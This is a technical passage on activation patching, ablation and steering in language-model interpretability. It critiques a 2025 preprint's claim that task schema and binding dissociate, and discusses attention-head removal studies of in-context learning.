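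Applying both patches together is another useful check. If they succeed independently, both should succeed on about 70% of prompts (0.85 × 0.82), and the model should answer "sushi" on those prompts. A rate far from 70% would mean the patches interact, though they might interact without sharing any component.

Such interactions can be large. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured them in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The model completed sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had identified 26 heads as mainly responsible for getting the name right. Ablating those 26 lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75 logits, but ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped while the 26 were intact, but pushed the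 model towards the wrong name once the 26 were ablated.

### The strength of a patch

A patch need not replace an activation completely. If $h_r$ is the recipient's activation and $h_d$ the donor's, the experimenter can insert

$$h(k) = h_r + k\,(h_d - h_r)$$

where $k = 0$ changes nothing, $k = 1$ is a full replacement, and anything above 1 overshoots the donor. Ahmad and colleagues use an equivalent scale and argue that conventional ablations are also points on it, at strengths nobody chose. Setting an activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, removes a different share of the signal in different prompts. Two ablations can therefore differ greatly in strength even when the experimenter treats both components in the same way.

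In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength $k$ of a few neurons that carry the model's verdict on whether a statement is true. Between $k = 0$ and $k = 1$, the contributions of later components changed roughly linearly. Lines fitted at 0, 0.5 and 1 predicted the responses at 0.25 and 0.75 with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Beyond 1 the responses levelled off, so an effect measured at $k = 3$ is weak evidence of what happens at normal strengths.

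The experimenter should plot both switch rates against the patch strength $k$ for both patches. A double dissociation is more convincing if both contrasts stay positive over a range of strengths. If the schema patch starts to switch the person as soon as it is strong enough to switch the kind of answer reliably, its selectivity at one strength was an accident.

Two patches with the same $k$ can still differ in size. A patch that moves the residual stream by 20 units is a bigger disturbance than one that moves it by 5, regardless of what information each carries. The obvious control is to add a random vector of the same length as the patch's shift at the same site, which should switch neither the kind of answer nor the person.

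Equal length doesn't guarantee equal disruption, because some layers are more sensitive than others. *Reading Without a Reader* instead controls for how far each ablation shifts the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This suits ablations better than patches, because a successful patch is meant to change the answer and therefore the probabilities.

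### Activations the model never produces

A patch can also create an internal state that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometrical example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on the origin, and two of them are $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$. This point is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre and so lies outside the disc, although each coordinate came from a natural activation. Grant and colleagues found that several common intervention methods produce states outside the natural distribution, including in their replication of an earlier experiment on binding.

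The departure is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network, but it can also activate a pathway that is normally inactive. In another example from Grant and colleagues, a network chooses class A whenever the total output of three hidden units is above zero. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and natural class B inputs activate none. The researchers take a class B input and add the difference between the average inputs of the two classes. The total rises to 0.5 and the network chooses A, as intended, but the increase comes entirely from the third unit, which no natural input activates. A patch could likewise turn "tennis" into "pizza" through a pathway that the model never uses when it computes the schema without a patch.

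One control is to patch a neighbouring position where the activations shift by a similar amount. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), two adjacent positions had equally small shifts, but patching one restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence and patching the other restored none. This rules out general disruption as the cause, but not a hidden pathway that only one of the positions can reach.

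Experimenters can also measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers), flags any activation more than 2 units from the average on a scale that adjusts for natural variation. If a flagged patch also has at least a tenth of the original effect, the library labels it potentially spurious.

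Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distances of this kind work. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, built so that no benchmark prompt activated them. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions depended on them. On a task in which the model chooses between "he" and "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance, because interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than those that worked through the model's own mechanism. The measure that *reward-lens* uses gave inconsistent results across models and tasks.

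Liu and Chen had more success looking downstream of the patch. Their test forces each later MLP unit back into the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when the pathway drove individual units out of range, but did much worse in most cases where every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

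In models without planted pathways, none of the successful full patches relied on units outside their natural range. This is reassuring for experiments that copy whole activations from real prompts. But the test would have missed nearly all pathways that rely on unnatural combinations.

Patches restricted to a subspace, a chosen set of directions within the activation, need more caution. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that they can create an illusion by activating a direction that is inactive in natural prompts. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the prompt asks for a food and −1 when it asks for a sport, but later layers do not use it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 in every natural prompt. The recipient is then $(-1, 0)$ and the donor $(1, 0)$. Copying the donor's component along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ moves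 the recipient to $(0, 1)$, which activates the second coordinate and changes the answer. Copying the whole activation gives $(1, 0)$, which leaves the answer unchanged. The control is therefore to check that patching the full activation at the same site also changes the answer.

The danger is greater when an algorithm searches for the subspace that best produces the desired answer. Liu and Chen trained such a search on models with planted pathways. Between 81% and 100% of the search's successes on the "he" or "she" task depended on those pathways when they drove units out of range. An experimenter who trains one subspace to give "pizza" and another to give "golf" is optimising for the double dissociation itself, so a high success rate is weak evidence about the model's own mechanisms.

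### Compensation after an ablation

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that whole attention layers can compensate for one another, as backup heads do. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to individual attention heads and to the full range of text that models train on. Compensation can hide the importance of a schema site. It can also preserve binding after an ablation that would otherwise have damaged it. The second problem is more serious because it makes an ablation look selective when it isn't.

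Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that appear to compensate for an ablation were already opposing the signal, and that ablation reduces this opposition. They dispute the idea that these components are backups waiting for a failure. Of the 81 candidates that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably to its strength, and 52 of those opposed it. If this is right, weaker ablations don't avoid compensation, because compensation shrinks in proportion to the damage. But the evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and from candidates whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so it may not cover every kind of compensation.

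*Copy Suppression* (2023) gives a way to find the components responsible. If component $c$ contributes $x_c$ to the right answer before the ablation and $y_c$ after it, its share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all the components downstream of the ablation. In GPT-2 small, two heads that normally oppose the right name accounted for 39% of the repair. The experimenter can then ablate the site together with its main compensators. If binding survives the ablation of the schema site alone but fails when the compensators go too, its survival depended on them. The combined ablation needs its own control, however, because the compensators may do other work for binding. Ablating them while the schema site is intact shows how much damage they cause by themselves.

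### What each intervention shows

At the schema site, the three interventions answer different questions.

| Intervention | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Patching from the donor | "Tennis" becomes "pizza" | The donor's activations are sufficient to impose a food answer on a prompt that asks for a sport |
| Ablation | The model no longer favours sports over foods | The model needs the site to maintain the schema in this prompt |
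| Steering with the average difference between food and sport prompts | "Tennis" becomes "pizza" | The direction is sufficient at that strength, whether or not the model normally uses it |

A component's sufficiency and necessity can differ greatly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both for one GPT-2 head that copies the right name. Restoring the head's activation in a corrupted run raised the score by 2.575 logits, but corrupting it in a clean run lowered the score by only 0.294. The difference comes from the head's interaction with the rest of the model. Other heads, which detect that a name has occurred twice, showed the opposite pattern. Restoring one alone did almost nothing, because the later heads that use its output were still corrupted.

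The size of this gap depends partly on the donor prompt. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings of heads by sufficiency and by necessity had a correlation of 0.996. When the prompts had different names throughout, the correlation fell to 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Replacing Tim and Anna with Omar and Eva makes copying visible, but it also makes such interactions more likely. The experimenter should therefore patch in both directions and repeat the experiment with donors that keep most of the recipient's words.

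*From Approximation to Emergence* considers the evidence for a mechanism strong if patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect extends to new examples. A real mechanism can still fail the ablation test if the model has a backup. If the schema patch gives "pizza" on 85% of prompts but the model still answers "tennis" after the schema site is ablated, the site can set the schema, but the model doesn't depend on that site. This result would still support a claim that the experimenter can change schema without changing binding, but not a claim that the model represents the schema only at that site.

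## What did the 2025 "Task Schema and Binding" study find, and is it a double dissociation?

In a December 2025 preprint, Chaeha Kim reports two kinds of patch. The schema patch shifts a model towards a different type of answer in 100% of trials, and the binding patch makes it adopt a different pairing in 62%. Kim concludes that task schema and binding have separable mechanisms, and calls the result a double dissociation. However, Kim does not report how often the schema patch also changes the pairing, or how often the binding patch also changes the type of answer. Without those rates, the experiment cannot show a double dissociation, though it provides good evidence that a task schema can transfer from one prompt to another.

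Kim contrasts this account with theories that treat in-context learning as a single process. Pan and colleagues had already proposed two processes, and *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* had used a mathematical model of training data to separate learning a new skill from retrieving one acquired in training. Kim adds the claim that interventions inside a model can separate the two processes.

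The study covers nine models with 370 million to 13 billion parameters. Eight are transformers, from the OPT, Pythia, BLOOM, Llama 2, GPT-2, Qwen2 and Falcon families. The ninth, Mamba, is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state and has no attention heads. Most of the detailed results come from OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers (0 to 23). The study compares the nine models on schema only, and applies the binding patch at a layer of OPT-1.3B.

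### Measuring the task schema

The schema patch replaces the output of late MLP layers at the query position with the output from a donor run. The donor's task is either the same type as the recipient's or a different type. If these layers carry the schema, the patch should enable the model to answer when the types match but not when they differ.

Kim expresses the effect as a preservation percentage, the patch's effect as a share of the effect that the demonstrations have on their own:

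$$\text{preservation} = 100 \times \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{baseline}}}{P_{\text{demonstrations}} - P_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Preservation of 100% means the patch helps as much as the demonstrations do, and 0% means it does not help. The Task Schema Gradient is preservation with a same-type donor minus preservation with a different-type donor. In Kim's headline result, the two values are 113.8% and 0.9%, so the gradient is 112.9 percentage points.

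Kim also ran the comparison on eight tasks in OPT-1.3B, patching the MLP output at layer 19, with 100 trials per task. These results are changes in probability, in percentage points, without the division.

| Task | Donor of the same type | Donor of a different type |
|---|---|---|
| Letter → number | +65.8 | +0.5 |
| Symbol → word | +76.5 | +0.2 |
| Antonym | +43.2 | −1.7 |
| Singular → plural | +21.1 | +0.1 |
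| Capital → country | +22.9 | −3.0 |
| Animal → sound | +91.5 | −9.3 |
| Profession → tool | +40.3 | −2.5 |
| Colour → object | +86.9 | +0.3 |

The contrast is large and in the same direction in every row, which makes general disruption an unlikely cause. But the two changes in the row for animal sounds can't share a baseline. A rise of 91.5 points requires a baseline of 8.5% or less, while a fall of 9.3 points requires one of 9.3% or more. Either the two conditions had different baselines or one of the figures is wrong.

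A schema alone could explain the 65.8-point rise in the row for letters and numbers if the rise is in the probability of numbers in general. If it is in the probability of one particular number, the patch must also have carried the pairing, because a schema that matches letters with numbers doesn't specify which number goes with K.

On this same task, Kim compared seven transformers. The gradient averaged 280% of the demonstrations' effect, ranging from 72% in Falcon-7B to 520% in OPT-1.3B. A patch is hard to imagine preserving five times the original effect, so the 520% probably reflects a small denominator. If it describes the same runs as the 65.3 points of selectivity in the table (65.8 minus 0.5), the demonstrations themselves raised the probability by only about 13 points. A very high gradient may therefore mean that the demonstrations had little effect, and ranking models by it would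 be a mistake.

Mamba showed a gradient from 5.7% in the middle half of its layers to 78.4% in the last quarter. This supports the claim that late layers matter in models other than transformers, but not the more specific claim about MLP layers, because Mamba doesn't have the separate attention and MLP layers of a transformer.

### Injecting a schema vector

Kim's best evidence comes from a different procedure. In Llama-2-7B, Kim extracted a vector from animal-sound demonstrations and added it to the model's activations on prompts with no demonstrations. The probability of the right sound rose from 0.32% to 68.5%. A random vector of the same length raised it to only 2.40%, and a vector from the capital-to-country task raised it to only 0.51%.

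The test items were not among the demonstrations used to make the vector, so the vector can't have contained the right sound for each new animal. It must have led the model to use what it already knew about animals, which is close to what a task schema should do. In the controls, neither a push of the same size in a random direction nor a push towards another task had much effect, so the result can't be explained by the size of the push alone or by a push towards just any task.

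Another of Kim's checks is less informative than it looks. Kim took one vector for letters and numbers, $A$, and another for animal sounds, $B_1$, and calculated

$$\hat{B} = A + (B_1 - A)$$

to show that schemas can be added and subtracted. But $A$ cancels, so $\hat{B}$ is just $B_1$. To answer the objection that this is trivial, Kim compared $\hat{B}$ with $B_2$, a vector from a separate set of demonstrations of the same task. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.976 (1 means the same direction), and injecting them gave 68.5% and 66.1%. This shows that different demonstrations of a task yield nearly the same vector, which is useful to know, but it says nothing about arithmetic on schemas.

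Kim also tested whether the order of the demonstrations mattered. Across all 24 orders of four name-and-sport demonstrations in Llama-2-7B, the mean gradient was 96.7%, and it never fell below 89.7%.

These findings concern only the schema. They would still hold if the late layers also carried the pairings, or if a single mechanism handled both the schema and the pairings.

### Two success rates

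To test the dissociation, Kim patched late MLP outputs (layers 18 to 23 of OPT-1.3B) from a prompt that pairs names with foods into a prompt that pairs names with sports. The output distribution moved towards foods in every trial. To test binding, Kim patched the whole residual stream after layer 22 from a prompt that pairs Tim with basketball into one that pairs him with tennis. The model answered "basketball" in 62% of trials.

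| Patch | Type of answer changed | Pairing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Late MLP outputs, layers 18–23 | 100% | Not reported |
| Residual stream after layer 22 | Not reported | 62% |

The empty cells are the ones that would show whether each patch is selective. The first would show whether the schema patch, when it moved the model towards foods, favoured the food paired with Tim in the donor prompt. If it did, the patch also transferred a pairing. The other cell would reveal little even if Kim had filled it, because both prompts in the binding experiment ask for a sport, so the binding patch cannot introduce a new type of answer.

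*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tests pairs of tasks in recurrent networks by removing one part of the activity at a time. It combines the results into a double dissociation index, which uses both the drop in accuracy on the task that the removal should impair and the collateral drop on the other task. A fuller measure than Kim's needs both, and Kim has no equivalent of the collateral drop.

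The two rates also use different measures. The binding patch succeeds only if one particular word becomes the model's top answer. The schema patch succeeds if the distribution shifts towards a category, which is a much easier test to pass. For example, if a patch raises the total probability of all foods from 0.1% to 2%, the distribution has shifted towards foods, but the model may still give "tennis" a 95% probability.

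If any rise in probability counts, almost any disturbance might pass the test. In a prompt about sports, the foods start with probabilities near zero, so a disturbance that spreads probability more evenly will tend to raise them. Kim's random-vector control doesn't address this, because it comes from the injection experiment and measures the probability of the correct answer.

Kim treats the gap between 100% and 62% as evidence that schema is robust and independent of context while binding is conditional. But the gap might disappear if both patches were judged by the same measure. The binding patch could well raise the probability of "basketball" in nearly every trial, and the schema patch might make a food the top answer in far fewer than all of them.

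### One site inside the other

Even with all four cells, the two sites would be a problem, because the residual stream contains the MLP outputs. At the query position, the stream after layer 22 is

$$h^{22} = h^{17} + \sum_{l=18}^{22}\left(a^l + m^l\right)$$

where $a^l$ and $m^l$ are what the attention heads and the MLP layer add in layer $l$. The schema patch replaces $m^{18}$ to $m^{23}$. The binding patch replaces the whole of $h^{22}$, including $m^{18}$ to $m^{22}$, so it covers five of the six outputs in the schema patch.

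This lets us predict one of the missing results. If the late MLP outputs carry the schema, then patching $h^{22}$ from a prompt about foods into a prompt about sports should also transfer the food schema. The "binding" patch would then change the type of answer as well as the pairing. Kim's account of the schema therefore implies that the binding patch is not selective. At best, the experiment could show a single dissociation, in which the schema patch leaves binding unchanged but the larger binding patch changes both.

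*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) provides independent evidence that binding information is present where Kim finds it best to inject the schema. The researchers gave 16 models prompts that paired eight nouns with eight action words, inserted 64 random tokens, and then asked about one noun. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the noun's correct partner from the residual stream at the query position. For OPT-1.3B, they used validation data to choose the layer, and in all three runs it was layer 19, the same one Kim recommends, though the two papers may count layers slightly differently.

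This makes it hard to say that schema and binding are in different places. It doesn't refute a division of labour within the layer, because a probe reads the residual stream and not the MLP outputs alone.

### Why only 62%?

The binding patch's success rate is surprisingly low for a patch applied so late. Only layer 23 remains after layer 22. If the patch replaces the residual stream at the query position, the recipient prompt can influence the answer only through that last layer's attention heads, which can still attend to "tennis". One would therefore expect the model to give the donor's answer almost every time.

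Other experiments with late patches suggest the same. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, patched the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, while models answered questions about short stories. In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, patching after layer 27 made the model assign the donor's answer more than 80% of the probability it normally assigns a correct answer. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) swapped the residual stream between two contexts for words with two meanings. For late layers, the overlap in predicted tokens was about 0.95.

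A simple explanation is that OPT-1.3B often gets the donor prompt wrong. If it answers "basketball" on only 62% of the donor prompts, a patch that copies its state perfectly will produce "basketball" about 62% of the time. Kim doesn't report accuracy on the donor prompts, but other figures make this explanation plausible. OPT-1.3B got 13 of 24 items (54%) right in a separate test set, and Ravulapalli and colleagues measured its accuracy at 53.5%, although their prompts were longer and more distracting. Kim's regression analysis of the binding patch used 200 trials, which would give a rate of 62% a margin of error of about 7 points.

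Kim offers a different explanation, that binding competes with the model's prior. A logistic regression on three features predicted with 90% accuracy whether the patch would succeed, compared with 62% for always predicting success. The most important feature was the target's baseline probability, and success was less likely when it was high. This effect may be real but not an effect on the transfer, because both prompts end with "Tim →". A strong prior for "tennis" would therefore also make the model more likely to fail to answer "basketball" in the donor run, before any patching.

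Kim could tell the two explanations apart by recalculating the success rate using only the donor prompts that the model answers correctly. If the rate rises to nearly 100%, the 62% mainly reflected the model's accuracy. If it stays near 62%, something in the last layer is limiting the patch's effect.

The 62% doesn't measure how much binding information the stream contains in either case. On the trials that OPT-1.3B got wrong, Ravulapalli and colleagues' probe could still identify the right partner 65% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight words in the prompt. The information was often there in a readable form, but the model failed to use it. A patch would copy that state along with the error.

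### A pairing or a finished word?

By layer 22 the model has probably already retrieved its answer, so the patch would transfer the word "basketball" and not the link between Tim and basketball. In Variengien and Winsor's experiment on Pythia-2.8b, the effect of a patch depended heavily on the layer. The donor prompt asked for the city in one story, and the recipient prompt asked for the main character's name in another. Patches up to about layer 13 changed nothing. At layers 15 and 16, the model named the city in the recipient's story, because the patch had carried only the question. After layer 27, it named the city in the donor's story, because the patch had carried the answer.

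More recent work finds the same progression for pointers. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) found that patching the last token in a vision-language model transferred a pointer to the right item at layers 23 to 29, and the donor's answer itself from layer 30. In a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the last token held the information for retrieving a partner only at layers 16 to 18.

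A successful patch at a late layer also can't show where the model computed the answer. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) makes this point about its own early experiments. Replacing the whole residual stream revealed the latest layer at which a patch succeeded, but not which earlier components had brought the information in. Kim's result at layer 22 is therefore compatible with binding at almost any earlier layer.

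The schema patch is open to the same objection. A prompt that pairs names with foods has a food as its answer, such as "pizza". The last few MLP layers act almost directly on the output, and *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) describes the output of such layers as additive updates to the model's scores over its vocabulary. Copying these outputs could therefore shift the distribution towards foods just by adding an update that favours "pizza", with no general schema involved.

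Kim's comparison of same-type and different-type donors doesn't rule this out, because a donor with a different type of task also has a different type of answer. The injection experiment is evidence against it, but it used a different model, task and procedure.

Earlier research offers some support for Kim's reading. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) found that MLP outputs can encode a function rather than a particular answer, and that this function works in new contexts. But the MLP layers were crucial when the model had to recall an answer from training, whereas removing some of them did comparatively little harm when the answer appeared in the prompt. Kim found the mechanism with animal sounds, which the model has to recall, so it would be risky to assume that it also operates in the name-and-sport prompts, which contain the answer.

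### The trade-off between schema and prior

Kim's other main claim is that models rely less on the task schema when they already have a strong prior for the answer. Across 28 combinations of task and model, the Task Schema Gradient fell as the prior rose (rank correlation −0.596, 95% interval −0.794 to −0.277). Kim left out four combinations in which the model was already at least 95% accurate. The mean gradient was 112.0% in the half of the combinations with priors below 0.1%, and 68.6% in the other half.

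A correlation of this size is worth following up, but the 28 points are not independent. Each model appears with several tasks and each task with several models, so one model with unusually high gradients affects several points. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the interval implies. Calculating the gradient also means dividing by the demonstrations' effect, which makes it unreliable when demonstrations help only a little.

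To explain the correlation, Kim proposes that the model mixes two distributions:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \alpha\,P_{\text{schema}}(y \mid D) + (1 - \alpha)\,P_{\text{prior}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the query, $D$ the demonstrations and $y$ a possible answer. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the prior gets stronger. With no prior, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the schema determines the answer.

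Kim describes the equation as a model of how in-context learning works, but it has no term for binding, one of the two mechanisms the paper is about. The schema term depends on the demonstrations but not on the query, so it is the same for Tim and for Anna. When $\alpha$ is 1, the model would have to give both the same distribution over sports. Only the prior term can distinguish them, and it does not depend on which sport the prompt pairs with each person.

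Kim also doesn't estimate $\alpha$. The correlation of −0.596 shows the direction in which the gradient changes, and the gradient can't be used as $\alpha$ because it reaches 520%.

Independent evidence suggests that demonstrations and prior knowledge do compete, but elsewhere. *Controllable Context Sensitivity* studied how a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B chooses between an answer in the context and one from memory. Layers 13 to 16 brought in the instruction about which source to follow, and the chosen answer arrived in later layers. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studied Pythia-1B on classification prompts whose demonstrated labels override the meaning of the words. In one test, the probability of the sensible answer, "dog", was 0.048, compared with 0.443 in a control prompt. Patching in activations from the control run at three of the 16 layers raised it to 0.431.

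Four attention heads accounted for most of the recovery, while patching MLP outputs contributed at most 6% in the layers reported. The conflict in that model therefore seems to be handled mainly by attention heads in the middle of the network. The task differs from Kim's, but the result is a reason to doubt that schema and prior are traded off in late MLP outputs.

### Results that contradict each other

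Kim gives two opposite accounts of how the prior affects binding. A table for OPT-1.3B, with 24 input-output pairs, shows 83.3% binding success for high-prior items and 41.7% for low-prior items. A later passage on content moderation reverses these figures, giving 41.7% success for high-prior targets.

The table might be compatible with the regression on the binding patch, because the two use "binding success" in different senses. A prior that favours the right answer should help the model in ordinary use, while one that favours the recipient's answer should hinder the donor's answer in the patching experiment. But the later passage swaps the numbers without explaining this, and Kim's practical advice to expect failures on familiar items depends on the swapped version. We can't tell from the table which direction is right, because it gives only the absolute values of the correlations. These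 are 0.26 to 0.28 with 24 items, so none is clearly different from zero.

The percentages are also odd. Kim defines the low-prior group as the items ranked beyond the 75th percentile, which is at most six of the 24 items. Two successes out of six would be 33.3% and three would be 50%, so 41.7% is impossible unless Kim ran each item more than once.

The analysis of why binding fails has a similar weakness. Kim sorted 11 errors into categories and found eight cases of "recency bias", three others, and none in which the model gave its zero-shot top answer (the answer it ranks highest without demonstrations). Kim concludes from this that the bottleneck is attention, not competition from the prior. But a sample of 11 errors is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28% for zero-shot top answers and anywhere from 39% to 94% for recency bias.

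"Recency bias" is also a misleading name, because Kim counts an error as recency bias if the model copies the output of any wrong demonstration. With four demonstrations, a model that picked one of the three wrong ones at random would pick the latest wrong one only a third of the time. These errors therefore show that the model mixes up the pairs, but not that it is more likely to copy recent ones. Sorting outputs also doesn't directly measure where the attention heads attended. The conclusion also conflicts with the mixing equation, which describes direct competition between schema and prior at the output.

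Several smaller results have problems too:

- Kim reports a correlation of −0.494 between the prior and the effect of demonstration order, with N = 8 task types and p = 0.033. With eight points, that correlation would have a p-value of about 0.21.
- When Kim removed attention heads one at a time, no head lowered accuracy by more than 4.17%, which Kim takes as a sign that the mechanism is spread over many heads. But 4.17% is exactly one item in 24. If the test used the same 24 items, it could not have detected any smaller effect, and the result is a count of one.
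- Kim says that negative examples, such as "Tim does NOT play basketball", disrupt the schema. With two positive and two negative examples, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.847 to 0.067. That is a measure of the correct pairing, so it can't show whether the model still knew that it should name a sport.
- The paper uses 0.1% as the threshold for a strong prior in its analysis and in one piece of advice, and 0.1, which is 10%, in later advice.

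Kim also applies the binding patch's 38% failure rate to systems in use, for example to estimate how many customer complaints a model would send to the wrong department. But this is the rate at which editing activations failed to replace one answer with another, so it can't predict how often an unedited model makes mistakes.

### What would complete the experiment

The easiest improvement would be to rescore the existing trials. If Kim kept the model's outputs, they would show whether the schema patch made the model name the food paired with Tim in the donor prompt, and how often a food became the top answer. They would also show what the model answered in the 38% of binding trials that failed. An answer of "tennis" would mean that the patch hadn't changed the recipient's answer, and a third sport would suggest an error in the donor run.

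New trials would need donors that differ from the recipient in both type and pairing, with both patches scored on both measures. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) provides a useful example. Small transformers had to infer, from a sequence of states, the fixed probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The experiment copied the internal task vector from one sequence into a run on another, then compared the model's prediction with that of an ideal predictor that takes the rule from the donor and the current state from the recipient. If only task information moves, the two predictions should match. In Kim's setting, the equivalent prediction for a schema patch is the food that the recipient prompt links to Tim. Testing this requires prompts that give each person both a food and a sport.

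The nested sites need a separate fix. One option is to patch the residual stream but keep the recipient's own late MLP outputs:

$$h^{22}_{\text{new}} = h^{22}_{\text{donor}} + \sum_{l=18}^{22}\left(m^l_{\text{recipient}} - m^l_{\text{donor}}\right)$$

This removes the overlap with the schema patch. If Kim's account is right, the new patch should still transfer the pairing, and a donor about foods should no longer make the model name a food. No prompt would produce the mixed state, so the experiment would need the usual controls for unnatural activations. Repeating the binding patch at every layer would show whether any layer transfers a pairing before the finished answer appears.

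Kim acknowledges that the study includes no model above 13 billion parameters, that its controlled tasks may not represent ordinary prompts, and that zero-shot probability is an imperfect measure of what a model already knows. Kim also calls control over binding incomplete, and suggests patching several layers at once or strengthening attention to the right demonstration. In a 20-trial pilot, strengthening attention gained 8 points. On two-step tasks, from letter to number to word, preliminary transfer was 94% for the first step and 67% for the second. Kim does not list the missing cross-measurements, the nested sites or the different scoring rules as limitations.

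No independent replication or revised version seems to have appeared by October 2026. Ravulapalli and colleagues, who tested binding in the same OPT model, don't cite the preprint. A repeat would take little compute, since OPT-1.3B runs on a single consumer graphics card and the design needs only forward passes.

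## What happens when the attention heads for recognising a task and for learning its mapping are removed?

Kim's experiment left two of the four cells empty. Yang and colleagues fill all four for a related pair of functions, the task recognition and task learning that Pan and colleagues distinguished. They score every attention head in a model for each function, remove the highest-scoring heads for one function at a time, and measure both functions after each removal. Removing the learning heads leaves recognition mostly intact. Removing the recognition heads damages both, but learning is measured by accuracy, which would almost certainly fall whenever recognition is damaged.

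### Scoring the heads

A model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's unembedding vector, a fixed list of numbers learned in training. Each head's output is one term in the stream, so it directly raises some tokens' scores and lowers others. Let $a$ be a head's output at the query position, and let the columns of $W$ be the unembedding vectors of the answer labels. The recognition score is the length of the part of $a$ that lies in the space these vectors span:

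$$R = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad P = W(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top$$

The learning score measures how far that part favours the right label over the wrong ones:

$$L = \frac{a \cdot (w_{\text{right}} - \bar{w}_{\text{wrong}})}{R}$$

Here $w_{\text{right}}$ is the right label's vector and $\bar{w}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average of the wrong labels' vectors. Yang and colleagues add up each score over 50 prompts per dataset and rank the heads by the totals.

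Suppose the labels are "positive" and "negative", with vectors $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and the review in the query is favourable. The third coordinate stands for everything unrelated to the labels.

| Head | Output | Recognition score, $R$ | Learning score, $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 2.5, 0) | 3.9 | 0.13 |
| B | (0.4, −0.3, 2) | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| C | (3, −3, 0) | 4.2 | 1.4 |

Head A pushes both labels up by nearly the same amount, so it helps the model answer with a label but hardly helps it choose one. Head B adds little to the label space but favours the right answer. Head C does both, so the formulas allow a head to be both kinds. A head that favoured "positive" on every prompt would gain on favourable reviews and lose as much on unfavourable ones, so a head must respond to the review to get a high learning total.

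In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, the top recognition heads are in layer 26.2 on average and the top learning heads in layer 16.9. The recognition heads come later because recognition, as scored here, means making the labels outscore every other word in the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues found that the right label outscores the wrong ones after a few layers, but irrelevant words outscore all the labels until much later. The model may therefore have identified the kind of task well before the labels outscore all other words, so these heads are not necessarily where it works out the schema.

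### Removing the heads

Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of heads of each kind, about 30 of the 1,024 in Llama3-8B, and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. They measured accuracy and the share of answers that were valid labels, whether right or wrong.

| Heads removed | Valid labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition heads | Fall from nearly 100% to about 20% | Falls to 20% or less |
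| Learning heads | Fall by about 10% | Falls by about 30% |

The pattern was similar in five other models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. In Llama3-8B, it also held when between 1% and 10% of the heads were removed.

An answer must be a valid label to be correct, so accuracy had to fall to 20% or lower, even if the model could still distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones perfectly. The same one-way dependence in scoring makes one half of a double dissociation between schema and binding impossible to find.

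The results don't cross over either, because removing the recognition heads was worse on both measures. Without its learning heads, the model chose among the labels roughly at random, which would still give an average accuracy of about 40% on these datasets. Damage to a single resource could produce this pattern if mild damage stops the model choosing well among the labels and severe damage stops it producing labels at all.

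### Accuracy among valid answers

A fairer measure of learning is accuracy among the valid answers:

$$\text{accuracy among valid answers} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{\text{share of valid labels}}$$

Suppose that after the recognition heads are removed, the model gives a valid label 20% of the time and the correct label 16% of the time. Then 80% of its valid labels are correct, so it has kept the mapping. If it gives the correct label only 8% of the time, then 40% of its valid labels are correct, which is no better than guessing, so it has lost the mapping too. Yang and colleagues describe a drastic fall in accuracy, which is compatible with either case.

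If the model guesses after the learning heads are removed, and 90% of its answers are valid, its accuracy should be about 36% (0.90 × 40.5%). A fall of 30 points to that level would mean that the intact model scored about 66%. That is plausible for this mix of datasets, but it is inferred from rounded numbers.

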